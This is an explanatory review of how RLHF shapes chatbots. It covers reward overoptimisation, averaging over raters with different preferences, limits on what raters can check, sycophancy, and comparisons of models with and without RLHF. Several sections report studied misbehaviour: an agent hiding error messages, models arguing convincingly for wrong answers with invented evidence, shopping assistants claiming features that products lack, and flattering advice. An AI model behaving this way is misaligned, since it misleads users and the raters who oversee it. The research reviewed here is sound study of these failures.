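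Raters liked the question almost as much as the advice: under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward gap of 0.2 means they would choose the advice 55% of the time. The question still becomes rarer, because the replies' probabilities must sum to one and a small $\beta$ magnifies small gaps. The question would need a reward of 0.88 to keep its 10% share and 1.32 to become as common as the advice. For the two to be equally common, raters would have to prefer the question in 58% of comparisons, because it starts with only a fifth of the advice's probability.

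Without the KL penalty, the best solution would be to give direct advice every time. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that the model would collapse onto one answer even if the rewards captured human preferences perfectly. They interpret the formula as Bayesian updating, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. Under this interpretation, training can fail because the rewards define the wrong target or because the model never reaches the target.

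The formula assumes that training can set the probability of every reply to every prompt independently and that it continues until it reaches the optimum. In practice, models share parameters across prompts, and training stops earlier. With InstructGPT's coefficient of 0.02, the clarifying question would fall to about one reply in 110,000 under the formula, but a limited training run may not come close to that.

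*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) restates a positive result by Skalse and colleagues. If raters see everything relevant and their choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with a single reward, unlimited comparisons determine that reward up to an added constant, which does not affect which model is best. Under these conditions, RLHF delivers what raters want, balanced against staying close to the starting model. The main theoretical objections concern cases where one of these conditions fails, or where the raters' reward leaves out something the user needs.

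### When a reply's value comes later

ChatGPT's trainers ranked single replies, a method that makes it hard to credit a clarifying question for the information it brings out later in the conversation. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that this is why chatbots rarely ask such questions.

The headache example shows how much the later benefit could matter. Suppose a fifth of the people who send this message already take painkillers on most days, which can itself cause headaches. Let suitable advice be worth 1 and unsuitable advice −2. Direct advice is then worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 on average. If the question always leads to suitable advice, but the delay reduces its value to the user by 0.1, it is worth 0.9. When these values are used as rewards and the hedge's reward stays at 0.2, the question's share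 rises from 10% to 65%.

Scoring single replies could still work if raters foresaw this benefit and gave the question 0.9. But the question is worth that much only if users answer it. If half of them left instead, and leaving was worth 0, the question would be worth 0.45, hardly more than immediate advice. Zhang and colleagues propose judging a question by the answer the model gives after the user replies. This improved accuracy in their tests with simulated users.

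### One score for people who want different things

Suppose 70% of raters always prefer brief advice and 30% always prefer a detailed explanation. Brief advice wins 70% of the comparisons, so the reward model learns a score gap of $\ln(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$. It would learn the same gap if every rater were unsure and chose the brief advice with a probability of 70%. Training then exaggerates the majority's preference. If both replies start with a probability of 50% and $\beta$ is 0.2, the brief one ends at 98.6%, and the 30% who want detail almost never get it. A $\beta$ of 1 would reproduce the 70/30 split.

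*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) examines *hidden context*, which is anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't part of the reward model's input, such as who the rater is. The paper proves that when there is hidden context, standard reward learning ranks answers by *Borda count*, the average probability that an answer beats the alternatives. The ranking therefore depends mostly on how often people prefer an answer, not on how much it matters to them.

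Their example is a college admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users have high incomes, and mentioning the grants takes away 1 point from each of them but gives each low-income student 10. Mentioning the grants then adds an average of 1.2 points per user, yet leaving them out wins 80% of comparisons. The same can happen with medical warnings, which may bore most readers but be vital to a few.

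Averaging sometimes works. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the learned ranking matches the ranking by average benefit if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer. But they also proved that no deterministic method can recover that ranking in every case from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. Raters may also gain by misreporting their preferences.

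*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how large the loss can be by dividing the best achievable average benefit by what the trained model delivers, in the worst case. In the paper's model, each user values every answer between 0 and 1, and a number $s$ sets how sharply choices respond to differences in value. If each user provides one comparison, every method has a worst-case ratio of at least about $s/2$. At $s = 5$, a user picks an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 more than 99% of the time, and the bound is about 2.5, so in the worst case any method would deliver at most about 40% of the best achievable average.

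RLHF has a worse guarantee, with a worst-case ratio that is at least about $s$ without a KL limit and can grow exponentially in $s$ with one. An alternative called Nash learning, which looks for a mix of answers that no other permitted mix beats on average, matches the lower bound of about $s/2$. Gölz and colleagues' bounds describe worst cases and don't show that ordinary users come close to them.

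The averaging problem also shrinks when the prompt shows what the user wants. If someone writes "explain in detail", the reward model can score detailed replies to that prompt higher. The problem is therefore largest for underspecified requests, where a clarifying question could reveal which kind of reply the user wants.

### When the score stops tracking quality

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured over-optimisation without paying for large numbers of human judgements. They used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of people and treated its "gold" score as the truth. This model labelled 100,000 comparisons, and they used most of these to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against a small reward model and tracked the gold score.

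They did this with reinforcement learning and also with *best-of-n sampling*, where the model writes $n$ answers and a program keeps the one with the highest score. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these curves fitted the change in gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d).$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods, but both curves rise and then fall. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = a/(2b)$, and the gain is gone by twice that distance. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$, for example, the gold score peaks at a KL divergence of 4 and returns to its starting level at 16. The reinforcement learning curve falls more slowly after its peak, reaching zero at about 2.7 times the peak distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of $n$ up to 1,000, and it then correctly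 predicted results up to 60,000.

Random error in the reward model can't explain the fall in quality by itself. If each score were true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise that varied as much as quality does, every extra point of score would still bring half a point of true quality on average, so quality would never fall as scores rose. Some other kind of error must contribute, for instance error on answers unlike those the reward model learned from.

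Larger reward models and more data both helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were barely better than chance. The KL penalty let training reach a higher reward-model score at a given KL distance, but no higher gold score, so its effect on true quality was like that of stopping early. Gao and colleagues warned that this finding may depend heavily on their training settings. The gold scores also came from another model, so the numbers can't be carried over to human judgement.

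DPO also suffers from overoptimization, even though it has no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve describing overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fitted DPO-type methods, with GPT-4 judging quality. Correcting for answer length did not remove the decline in quality.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of preference data. They model answers as having independent, normally distributed quality with standard deviation $\sigma$, and prove that the true gain can't exceed

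$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $K$ is the permitted KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons and $p$ is the share of all answers that are candidates for a given prompt. Beyond a certain distance, only more data can raise this ceiling, and data raises it slowly. Going from 200,000 comparisons to 2 million raises it by about 9% if every answer is a candidate for every prompt, and by about 18% if one in a thousand is. In tests with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, a curve of this form explained 97% to 99% of the variation. Real answers resemble one another, so the assumption of independence is a strong one, but the result gives developers a reason to match the amount of optimisation to the amount of data.

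### What raters cannot check

St John's wort, a herbal remedy, can make the contraceptive pill less effective. A labeler who doesn't know this may like a reply that calls the combination safe as much as one that warns against it. Both replies then get the same reward, and the formula multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, so training doesn't shift the odds towards the correct reply. It still rewards qualities that labelers can see. If they choose confident wording 57% of the time, training with a $\beta$ of 0.2 multiplies the odds of that wording by about 4.1, whether or not the reply is correct.

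Lang and colleagues analysed a more general version, in which raters see only part of what happened and form a belief about the rest. Standard RLHF then maximises how good the result looks to raters who hold that belief. In one example, a software agent hides the error message from a failed installation. If the rater takes a clean log as a good sign, training rewards the agent for hiding errors.

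"When Your AIs Deceive You" proves that if RLHF selects a model that isn't truly the best, that model must have at least one of two faults compared with the best one. In *deceptive inflation*, the model scores better but leads raters to overestimate its results more. In *overjustification*, it gives up real value so that raters underestimate it less. A medical reply that buries the main advice under reassuring detail would resemble overjustification.

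Knowing exactly what raters believe doesn't always solve this. Lang and colleagues showed that different rewards can lead the same raters to make identical choices, so no amount of comparison data can distinguish those rewards. In small simulations, a method that accounted for the rater's limited view found the best behaviour in three of four cases where standard RLHF had failed.

The proofs don't rule out the possibility that a reward model might learn what accurate answers look like from questions that labelers can check, and apply this to questions they can't. Lang and colleagues rule out a general solution only "without further assumptions" about how learning generalises. Whether reward models do this is a question for experiments, including those on the mistakes that human raters make.

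Raters can't check some facts because they lie in the future. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that an immediate rating depends on the rater's forecast of the outcome, and that the reply can influence this forecast. Training therefore favours replies that create optimistic expectations. Their remedy is to simulate the outcome and show it to the rater before the rating. The simulation can be inaccurate, but its errors don't depend on how good the reply made the outcome sound, so making it sound better doesn't raise the rating.

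They tested this on shopping assistants, with a larger language model playing the customer and rater. When the ratings were immediate, satisfaction rose during training but the customer's real benefit fell below zero, partly because the assistant claimed that products had features they lacked. When the ratings took simulated outcomes into account, both satisfaction and real benefit rose. Doing the same for medical advice would require a believable simulation of illness, which is much harder than checking whether a television has the right resolution.

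### When preference training increases sycophancy

A user's false belief combines several of these problems, since raters may share the belief or simply find agreement pleasant. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training makes a model more likely to endorse such a belief. Let $p$ be the probability that the starting model agrees with it. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over its agreeing replies and $m_0$ the same average over its correcting replies. For a perfectly trained model, the probability of agreement changes by

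$$\frac{p(1-p)}{Z}\,(m_1 - m_0).$$

Agreement therefore increases exactly when $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$. Suppose that the reward for every agreeing reply is 0.2 higher than for every correcting one, so that raters prefer agreeing replies 55% of the time. With $\beta$ at 0.2, training raises a model's rate of agreement from 30% to 54%. If the model already assigned high probability to the facts and agreed only 1% of the time, the rate rises to just under 3%.

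Light training shifts the model toward whichever kind of reply, agreeing or correcting, earns the higher average reward. Shapira and colleagues traced this back to the raters' average log-odds of preferring agreement to correction. Even if raters mildly prefer agreement in most cases, their strong rejection of a few agreeing replies can outweigh those preferences. Under heavier training, a few agreeing replies with very high scores can shift the model toward agreement even if corrections score better on average.

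They tested how often public reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they told a model to write 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, so the replies may not match what it would have written without those instructions. Agreement earned the higher average reward on about 30% to 40% of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring of several replies made agreement more common on these questions and less common on the rest. Preference training can therefore reduce sycophancy as well as increase it, although in their test a model trained with PPO was more sycophantic overall than its supervised counterpart.

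Shapira and colleagues also conjecture, but haven't tested, that sycophancy grows when the person who wrote the prompt rates the reply, since people may favour answers that match their own mistakes. If they are right, thumbs-up ratings from users carry more of this risk than rankings by independent labelers.

As a remedy, they derived the smallest change to the trained model that stops agreement from rising above its starting level. This is equivalent to subtracting $\beta\log(m_1/m_0)$ from the reward of any reply that endorses a false belief, whenever that number is positive. In the example above, the deduction is 0.2. To apply it, a developer must be able to detect agreement reliably and must already know that the belief is false, which the raters may have been unable to tell for a medical question.

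### What the proposed remedies would change

The most direct way to catch errors that lay people miss is to use better-qualified raters. A pharmacist would rank the two replies about St John's wort correctly. Expert time is expensive, so Lang and colleagues suggest mixing a few evaluations based on full information with many cheaper ones. Expertise wouldn't remove the other problems, though, because physicians also disagree with each other, and a physician who scores one reply at a time still has to guess what a clarifying question would reveal.

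A reward model can also estimate how uncertain or disputed its score is. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models to predict a range of scores for each reply, using data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. They tested the models on "jailbreak" prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A standard reward model scored the harmful reply higher 25% of the time. One of their versions did so 32% of the time when judged by its average scores, but only 13% when judged by the low end of each range. That version's accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons was 66%, against 68% for the standard model. Other researchers combine several reward models, or lower uncertain scores, to limit over-optimisation. These methods don't help when all the raters make the same mistake, because there is no disagreement to detect.

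Conversation-level rewards account for benefits that appear only later in a conversation. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026), for example, adds an estimate of a question's later value to its immediate reward. Verifiable rewards can do something similar without human approval. In *When and What to Ask* (2026), a language model acting as judge penalises answering too soon, rewards questions about the missing details and compares the final answer with a hidden correct one. This requires someone to know in advance what the user left out and what the right answer is, which is feasible for a prepared test case but not for most real consultations.

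We can't calculate from theory how large any of these effects is in ChatGPT, because OpenAI has not published the rewards, the starting probabilities or the strength of the KL penalty ($\beta$). Even the direction of an effect can depend on these values. With $\beta$ at 1 instead of 0.2, the probability of the clarifying question about headaches would rise slightly, from 10% to 10.7%, because it would gain more from the decline of the vague hedge than it lost to direct advice.

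Other parts of development can also counteract preference training's effect on sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues cite earlier studies in which larger models were more sycophantic, but *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites a comparison of 17 models in which alignment training increased sycophancy, while greater scale and reasoning training made models more resistant to it. The current ChatGPT has had much more of both than the models for which OpenAI first described RLHF.

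## Comparisons of models with and without RLHF: following instructions and being useful

An experiment can show how large RLHF's effects are if the models it compares differ only in their training. The InstructGPT study came close to this. Ouyang and colleagues compared GPT-3 at three sizes (1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters) with fine-tuned versions that had the same architecture and original training. Labelers judged the models' answers to prompts from customers who had supplied none of the training prompts.

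### InstructGPT against GPT-3

Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of the largest GPT-3 model 85 ± 3% of the time. They even preferred the smallest InstructGPT model's answers to the largest GPT-3 model's, so on these prompts the training helped more than making the model 100 times larger.

GPT-3 does better with a good prompt, so two OpenAI researchers each spent an hour with the model and wrote their two best few-shot prompts. They chose the one whose answers earned the highest reward-model score. Even with that prompt before each request, GPT-3 lost to InstructGPT in 71% of comparisons (± 4 percentage points).

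The test prompts might have favoured InstructGPT, because customers had written them for early versions of it. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison with prompts customers had sent to GPT-3. The results barely changed, although the larger InstructGPT models did slightly worse.

The labelers might also have favoured a model trained to suit their own tastes. To check this, Ouyang and colleagues hired a separate group who had produced no training data and had not taken the screening test. This group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original 40 labelers, so the model had not merely learned the original group's quirks. But the new labelers came through the same two companies, so their agreement is weak evidence about what the customers would have chosen.

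Labelers also recorded specific faults. InstructGPT attempted the right task and kept to explicit limits, such as a maximum number of paragraphs, more often than GPT-3. On tasks where the answer should use only the supplied text, such as summarization, it made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. These measures reflect task success more directly than general preference does, but they still rely on human judgment. InstructGPT performed worse when a request combined several limits, such as a list of ten films made in the 1930s and set in France.

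Gains in truthfulness were smaller. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, human raters found most InstructGPT models somewhat more truthful than GPT-3 and the smallest slightly less truthful. Two of the test's designers pointed out to OpenAI that the automatic scoring had exaggerated the gains.

The results on offensive language depended on the prompt. When told to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that instruction the advantage disappeared, and when told to be toxic, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3. We would expect this from a model that follows explicit instructions better but has learned less about what users leave unstated. InstructGPT did no better than GPT-3 on two tests of social bias, which check whether a model gives a stereotyped sentence a different probability from its counterpart. It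 also scored lower than GPT-3 on some language tests, as described earlier, but higher on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion.

InstructGPT sometimes improved the form of an answer without improving its content. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, GPT-3 wrote about tasting "the essence of enlightenment". InstructGPT replied that some experts believe eating a sock helps the brain come out of its altered state, listed other theories, and noted that no hard evidence supports them. This reads much more like an answer, but it doesn't reject the premise that people need to eat socks. Ouyang and colleagues chose the prompt to illustrate this fault, which they suspected arose because the training data contained too few false premises for the model to learn to reject them.

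### What each training step added

The 85% figure covers both supervised fine-tuning and preference training. Labelers liked plain GPT-3 least, then GPT-3 with the few-shot prompt, then the SFT model, and they liked the models trained with reinforcement learning best. The two win rates allow a rough estimate of how much each step contributed. Under the Bradley–Terry model, they correspond to score gaps of

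$$\ln\frac{0.85}{0.15} \approx 1.73 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \ln\frac{0.71}{0.29} \approx 0.90.$$

The prompt alone therefore closed nearly half of the gap between GPT-3 and InstructGPT, without any training. Because the SFT model did better than the prompted one, preference training must account for less than 0.90 log-odds of the gap. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, InstructGPT would beat the SFT model more than 50% but less than 71% of the time, which is a real gain but well below 85%.

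Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) reduced the rate of invented facts, but preference training then undid part of that improvement. In OpenAI's January 2022 announcement of InstructGPT, the rate was 41% for GPT-3, 8% for the SFT model and 17% for InstructGPT, slightly below the 21% in the paper. Labelers still preferred InstructGPT's answers, perhaps partly because they had put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness while producing the training data.

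The choice of training examples also mattered. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on two public collections of language tasks, FLAN and T0, using about a million examples from each. Labelers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time. Both models did about as well as GPT-3 with the few-shot prompt and worse than the SFT model, which was trained on only about 13,000 examples. The public collections consisted largely of tasks that are easy to score, such as classification, while OpenAI's customers mostly wanted open-ended writing.

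Open models make it possible to compare the steps on newer systems. The Allen Institute for AI published scores for Tülu 3 (2024) after each stage of training. In the 8-billion-parameter version, moving from SFT to preference training with DPO had very different effects on different measures:

| What the test measures | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping to limits that a program can check, such as a word count | 73% | 81% |
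| Winning against GPT-4 Turbo's answers, with GPT-4 Turbo as judge and a correction for length | 12% | 34% |
| Recalling little-known facts | 29% | 29% |

Preference training improved instruction-following on a measure that does not depend on raters' taste. The gain in preference was much larger, and knowledge of little-known facts did not change. The middle row probably overstates the benefit, because most of the training preferences came from GPT-4o, a model closely related to the judge. The first row is the best evidence here that learning from preferences makes models better at following instructions as well as more appealing, though Tülu 3's preference data included pairs chosen specifically to teach instruction-following.

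### Knowledge, calibration and variety

OpenAI made a similar comparison in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), using the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams. GPT-4's base model averaged 73.7%, and the version trained with RLHF averaged 74.0%. A multiple-choice question makes clear what kind of answer is expected, so a base model can use its knowledge without having learned to follow instructions. The result supports the view that RLHF affects how readily a model uses its knowledge far more than how much it knows.

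*Calibration* got worse after the additional training. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right about 80% of the time when it gives an answer a probability of 80%. On a set of multiple-choice questions, the average gap between probability and accuracy was under 1 percentage point for the base model and about 7 points after the additional training. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey of the method, also warns that RLHF models may lose the calibration of their base models. This is probably because base-model training rewards probabilities that match how often things occur, whereas RLHF shifts them towards answers with higher rewards. ChatGPT users never see these internal probabilities, so the finding doesn't show directly that the model's wording became overconfident.

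In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Robert Kirk and colleagues (2023) compared how well models trained with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and with RLHF handle unfamiliar inputs. They trained models to summarise and to follow instructions, then tested them on inputs unlike the training data. For example, models trained to summarise Reddit posts had to summarise news articles. RLHF models performed better than SFT models, and their advantage tended to grow as the inputs differed more from the training data. But when given the same prompt repeatedly, RLHF models produced much less varied answers than SFT models.

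Theory predicts this similarity between answers when the KL penalty is small. It is a drawback for someone who repeatedly asks for story ideas, but not for someone who wants to know how to reset a router.

Attributing a loss of variety to RLHF requires knowing which models were trained with it. A widely read online post described how OpenAI's text-davinci-002 kept returning to the same few answers, and its title blamed RLHF for this. The same writer's follow-up, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, reported that multiple credible sources said the model had not been trained with RLHF. OpenAI afterwards explained that it had fine-tuned the model on written examples and on model answers that labelers had given the top score. Human approval had therefore shaped the model without reinforcement learning. Supervised training on selected answers can evidently narrow a model's output too, so an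 SFT model is not a neutral baseline for variety.

### Whether a few good examples would do as well

Preference training may not be worth the trouble if a prompt and a few thousand examples already achieve most of the gain. Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work on learning from human preferences, took roughly this view of its commercial importance, writing in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that imitation learning "works nearly as well". This puzzled a commenter, because ChatGPT had just become a success and RLHF was "approximately the only difference from GPT-3". The comparison was poor because ChatGPT also had a newer base model, example conversations written by trainers, and a public chat window.

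In *LIMA*, Chunting Zhou and colleagues (2023) argued for training models on examples. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA base model on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers, with no preference training. Human raters found its answers as good as or better than those of text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF, in 65% of cases. They found its answers as good as or better than those of GPT-4, a more heavily trained model, in 43% of cases and preferred GPT-4's in the other 57%. The paper proposed that a model learns almost all its knowledge in pretraining, and that later training mainly teaches it which style to use with people. However, LIMA and the models it was compared with had different base models, so these results don't isolate the effect of RLHF.

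*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023), by Bill Yuchen Lin and colleagues, tested whether prompting could replace fine-tuning. The researchers first compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 token by token. At about 78% of positions, the token the chat model produced was also the base model's most likely token, and the differences were mostly stylistic, such as opening phrases and disclaimers. They then gave base models a prompt with three fixed examples and general instructions. Judged mainly by GPT-4, strong base models came close to their fine-tuned counterparts and sometimes beat them. A 2024 follow-up by Hao Zhao and colleagues found that this kind of prompting still fell short of fine-tuning on an established test of conversation, especially with more capable base models.

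A count of changed tokens can understate how much training matters, because a few tokens can decide an answer. Replacing "safe" with "unsafe" in a hundred-word reply about two medicines changes one word but reverses the advice. Raters may also miss the difference between a model that gives good answers and one that has only learned their style. Arnav Gudibande and colleagues showed this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They trained open models to copy ChatGPT's replies, and crowdworkers rated the models as competitive with ChatGPT. But in tests of specific abilities, the models had closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT on tasks that the replies they were trained on didn't cover well.

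RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* rejects the idea that training after the base model is "a cosmetic layer", citing how far such training has come. Much of the recent progress came from verifiable rewards and training in reasoning, so it is weak support for preference training in particular. For simple requests to a strong base model, the evidence favours the cosmetic view, since a prompt or a few examples seem to achieve most of what raters notice. The case for preference training is stronger when requests differ from the examples or carry several conditions, as results from Kirk and colleagues and from Tülu 3 suggest.

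### Agreement in the preference data

Many of these results are based on which answer a person or a model prefers. If those preferences have little to do with whether an answer helps, part of the measured gain is illusory. Sycophancy is the most studied example of this mismatch between preference and usefulness.

Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for sycophancy in the helpfulness part of hh-rlhf, a public Anthropic dataset of human comparisons. They described each pair of answers by 23 features, such as whether an answer matched the user's beliefs, and fitted a statistical model to predict which answer people had chosen. It correctly predicted 71.3% of unseen comparisons, about the same as a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data. With the other features held equal, people tended to choose the answer that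 matched the user's beliefs.

In further tests, both human raters and preference models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports that the answers in the human test came from a model instructed to deceive. The test therefore shows that flattering errors can win approval, but not that ordinary RLHF produces errors of that quality.

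Later work has found weaker effects. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examined hh-rlhf and two other collections, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, accounting for whether the user's claim was valid. People's preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but many pairs were tied, and the size of the effect varied between collections. The largest differences often occurred where agreeing was appropriate. If a user correctly says that antibiotics don't cure colds, an answer that agrees is better, so counting all agreement as sycophancy would misclassify a preference for that answer.

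Sycophancy may come from supervised fine-tuning data as well as preference data. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) compared the data used at each training stage of several open models. The researchers identified a direction in each model's internal activity that corresponds to sycophancy, then measured how strongly the training examples pointed along it. Supervised examples and preference data scored about equally except in OLMo 3, another model family from the Allen Institute, where the preference data scored higher. The measure depends on how well the chosen direction separates sycophancy from ordinary warmth.

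Shapira and colleagues showed theoretically that even a small bias in the data can have a large effect on the model. How much the bias matters in practice depends on how hard the developer trains against the reward, which can't be determined from the data alone.

### Wrong answers that look right

Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes answers better or only makes them look better. They chose two tasks with known right answers, so they could compare people's approval of an answer with whether it was correct.

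In the first task, a model read a story or article of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on written examples and then trained it with PPO, once using a reward model made for the task and once using a general one trained on choices from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. In the second task, a 7-billion-parameter coding model wrote programs and was rewarded automatically for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. This imitated human checkers, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

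Thirty-five experienced readers and ten students with programming experience then judged answers to 250 questions per task, without knowing whether an answer came from before or after RLHF. Readers had three minutes per question and programmers ten, and both earned more for correct judgements. The models became hardly any more accurate, but the evaluators approved of their answers more often:

| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programming |
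|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | 42.9%, 58.5% | 40.8%, 48.2% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| Share of wrong answers they accepted, before and after | 41.0%, 65.1% | 46.7%, 70.2% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

After RLHF with the task-specific reward, readers choosing between two options were wrong more than half the time, which is worse than random guessing. The trained model argued more consistently for its wrong answers and invented more plausible evidence, including statistics. Its programs became harder to read, and wrong ones could pass every test an evaluator wrote. Evaluators had not become lazier, since readers used their full three minutes with both models and programmers spent slightly longer on the RLHF model's programs.

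Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the original study's code. During training, the program cut the stories so short that about 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models were never given the story. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward could depend only on how convincing an argument sounded. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original setup, the trained model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

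They then repeated the general-reward version with a newer model, Llama 3.1, which could reason before answering. Both Llama 3.1 and the reward model saw the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original version. Most of the improvement came from restoring the missing information. With Llama 3.1 and the shortened stories, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose.

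The original study's lead author argued that it was realistic for the reward model to be given only part of the story, because human judges in earlier research hadn't seen all of it either. Chandna and colleagues replied that those judges had other aids and that the paper had not mentioned the restriction. Their own check covered one of the three settings and did not repeat the human evaluation. They accept the general point that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

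Given this dispute, the experiment is poor evidence that RLHF usually makes models more misleading, because a competent developer would give the reward model the text. It is better evidence about what happens when the reward can't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, as when lay labelers can't check medical answers. Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness. Those models became more accurate, and their remaining errors misled people far less often.

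### Advice that people prefer

Questions about personal conflicts have no answer key, so researchers have to study how advice affects the people who receive it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied these effects in three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States, reported in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*.

Researchers measured how often 11 models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, endorsed what users had done or planned to do. The models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. On 2,000 Reddit posts where forum members had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average.

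In the most realistic experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. The researchers randomly assigned them to a sycophantic version, which endorsed their behaviour, or one that challenged it. Afterwards, those who used the sycophantic version rated themselves about 1.0 point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, and their willingness to apologise or make amends was 0.5 points lower. They also rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were 13% more willing to use it again. Shifts in judgement were larger in the other two experiments, which used invented conflicts. When participants in those experiments wrote to the other person involved, 50% of those who had read sycophantic advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

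In one experiment, researchers told some participants that a person had written the advice and others that an AI had. Those told it was an AI trusted the source less, but the flattery influenced them just as much. Stanford (2026) reported that participants considered the sycophantic and the challenging AI equally objective, perhaps because the flattering replies used neutral, academic language and seldom said outright that the user was right.

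Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University questioned the human baseline in a letter to *Science*, which Simanaitis (2026) quotes in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*. Meng wrote that highly rated comments by strangers may not show how people really talk to each other, that humans flatter too, and that less flattery might make a chatbot seem less empathetic. In their reply, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, the researchers agreed that no single baseline is perfect. They had chosen outsiders with no stake in the conflict as a baseline because people often treat AI as a neutral outside opinion, and a second baseline using crowdworkers gave similar results. Meng's objection applies only to the comparison of models with people, since the experiments compared two kinds of AI advice with each other.

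The experiments had no neutral chatbot, so they can't show whether the sycophantic version made people more stubborn, the challenging one made them more conciliatory, or both. They measured intentions after one conversation, and apologising isn't always the right thing to do. They also didn't compare models with and without RLHF, since the researchers created both versions of the chatbot themselves. They do show that users can give higher ratings to advice that leaves them less willing to repair a relationship.

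The outsiders in the human baseline sided with the user less often than the models did. Like independent labelers, these outsiders had no stake in the matter, so the result fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture that users' own ratings encourage sycophancy more than independent labelers' rankings do.

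## Simulated conversations: keeping track of what the user wants over many turns

The advice experiments let people talk to a chatbot for eight rounds, but they measured the users' attitudes, not whether the chatbot kept track of what the users had said. Researchers usually study this aspect of coherence in conversations with simulated users.

A base model given a transcript may write the user's next message as well as its own. Training on example conversations largely stopped this. In 2022 Anthropic had people chat with its models and choose between alternative replies during the conversation, which produced the hh-rlhf data. Raters preferred the models trained on those choices. MT-Bench, a 2023 test, followed each of 80 questions with a second one that built on the first, and a language model graded the answers. The best models now score above 9 out of 10 on MT-Bench, according to *Hy-MultiTurn*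 (2026), a newer conversation test, so their scores barely distinguish them.

MT-Bench also left out the common case where a user forgets a detail and adds it two messages later. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) call tests like MT-Bench *episodic*, because each request relates to the previous one but a grader can judge it separately. A forgotten detail makes the task harder, because the model has to merge the pieces into one request or ask for the missing one.

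### Asking what a person would ask

People use what linguists call *grounding acts* to check that they understand each other as they talk. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) counted three of these acts: clarifying questions ("Do you mean your manager?"), follow-up questions ("Are you happy about the new job?") and acknowledgements ("I see").

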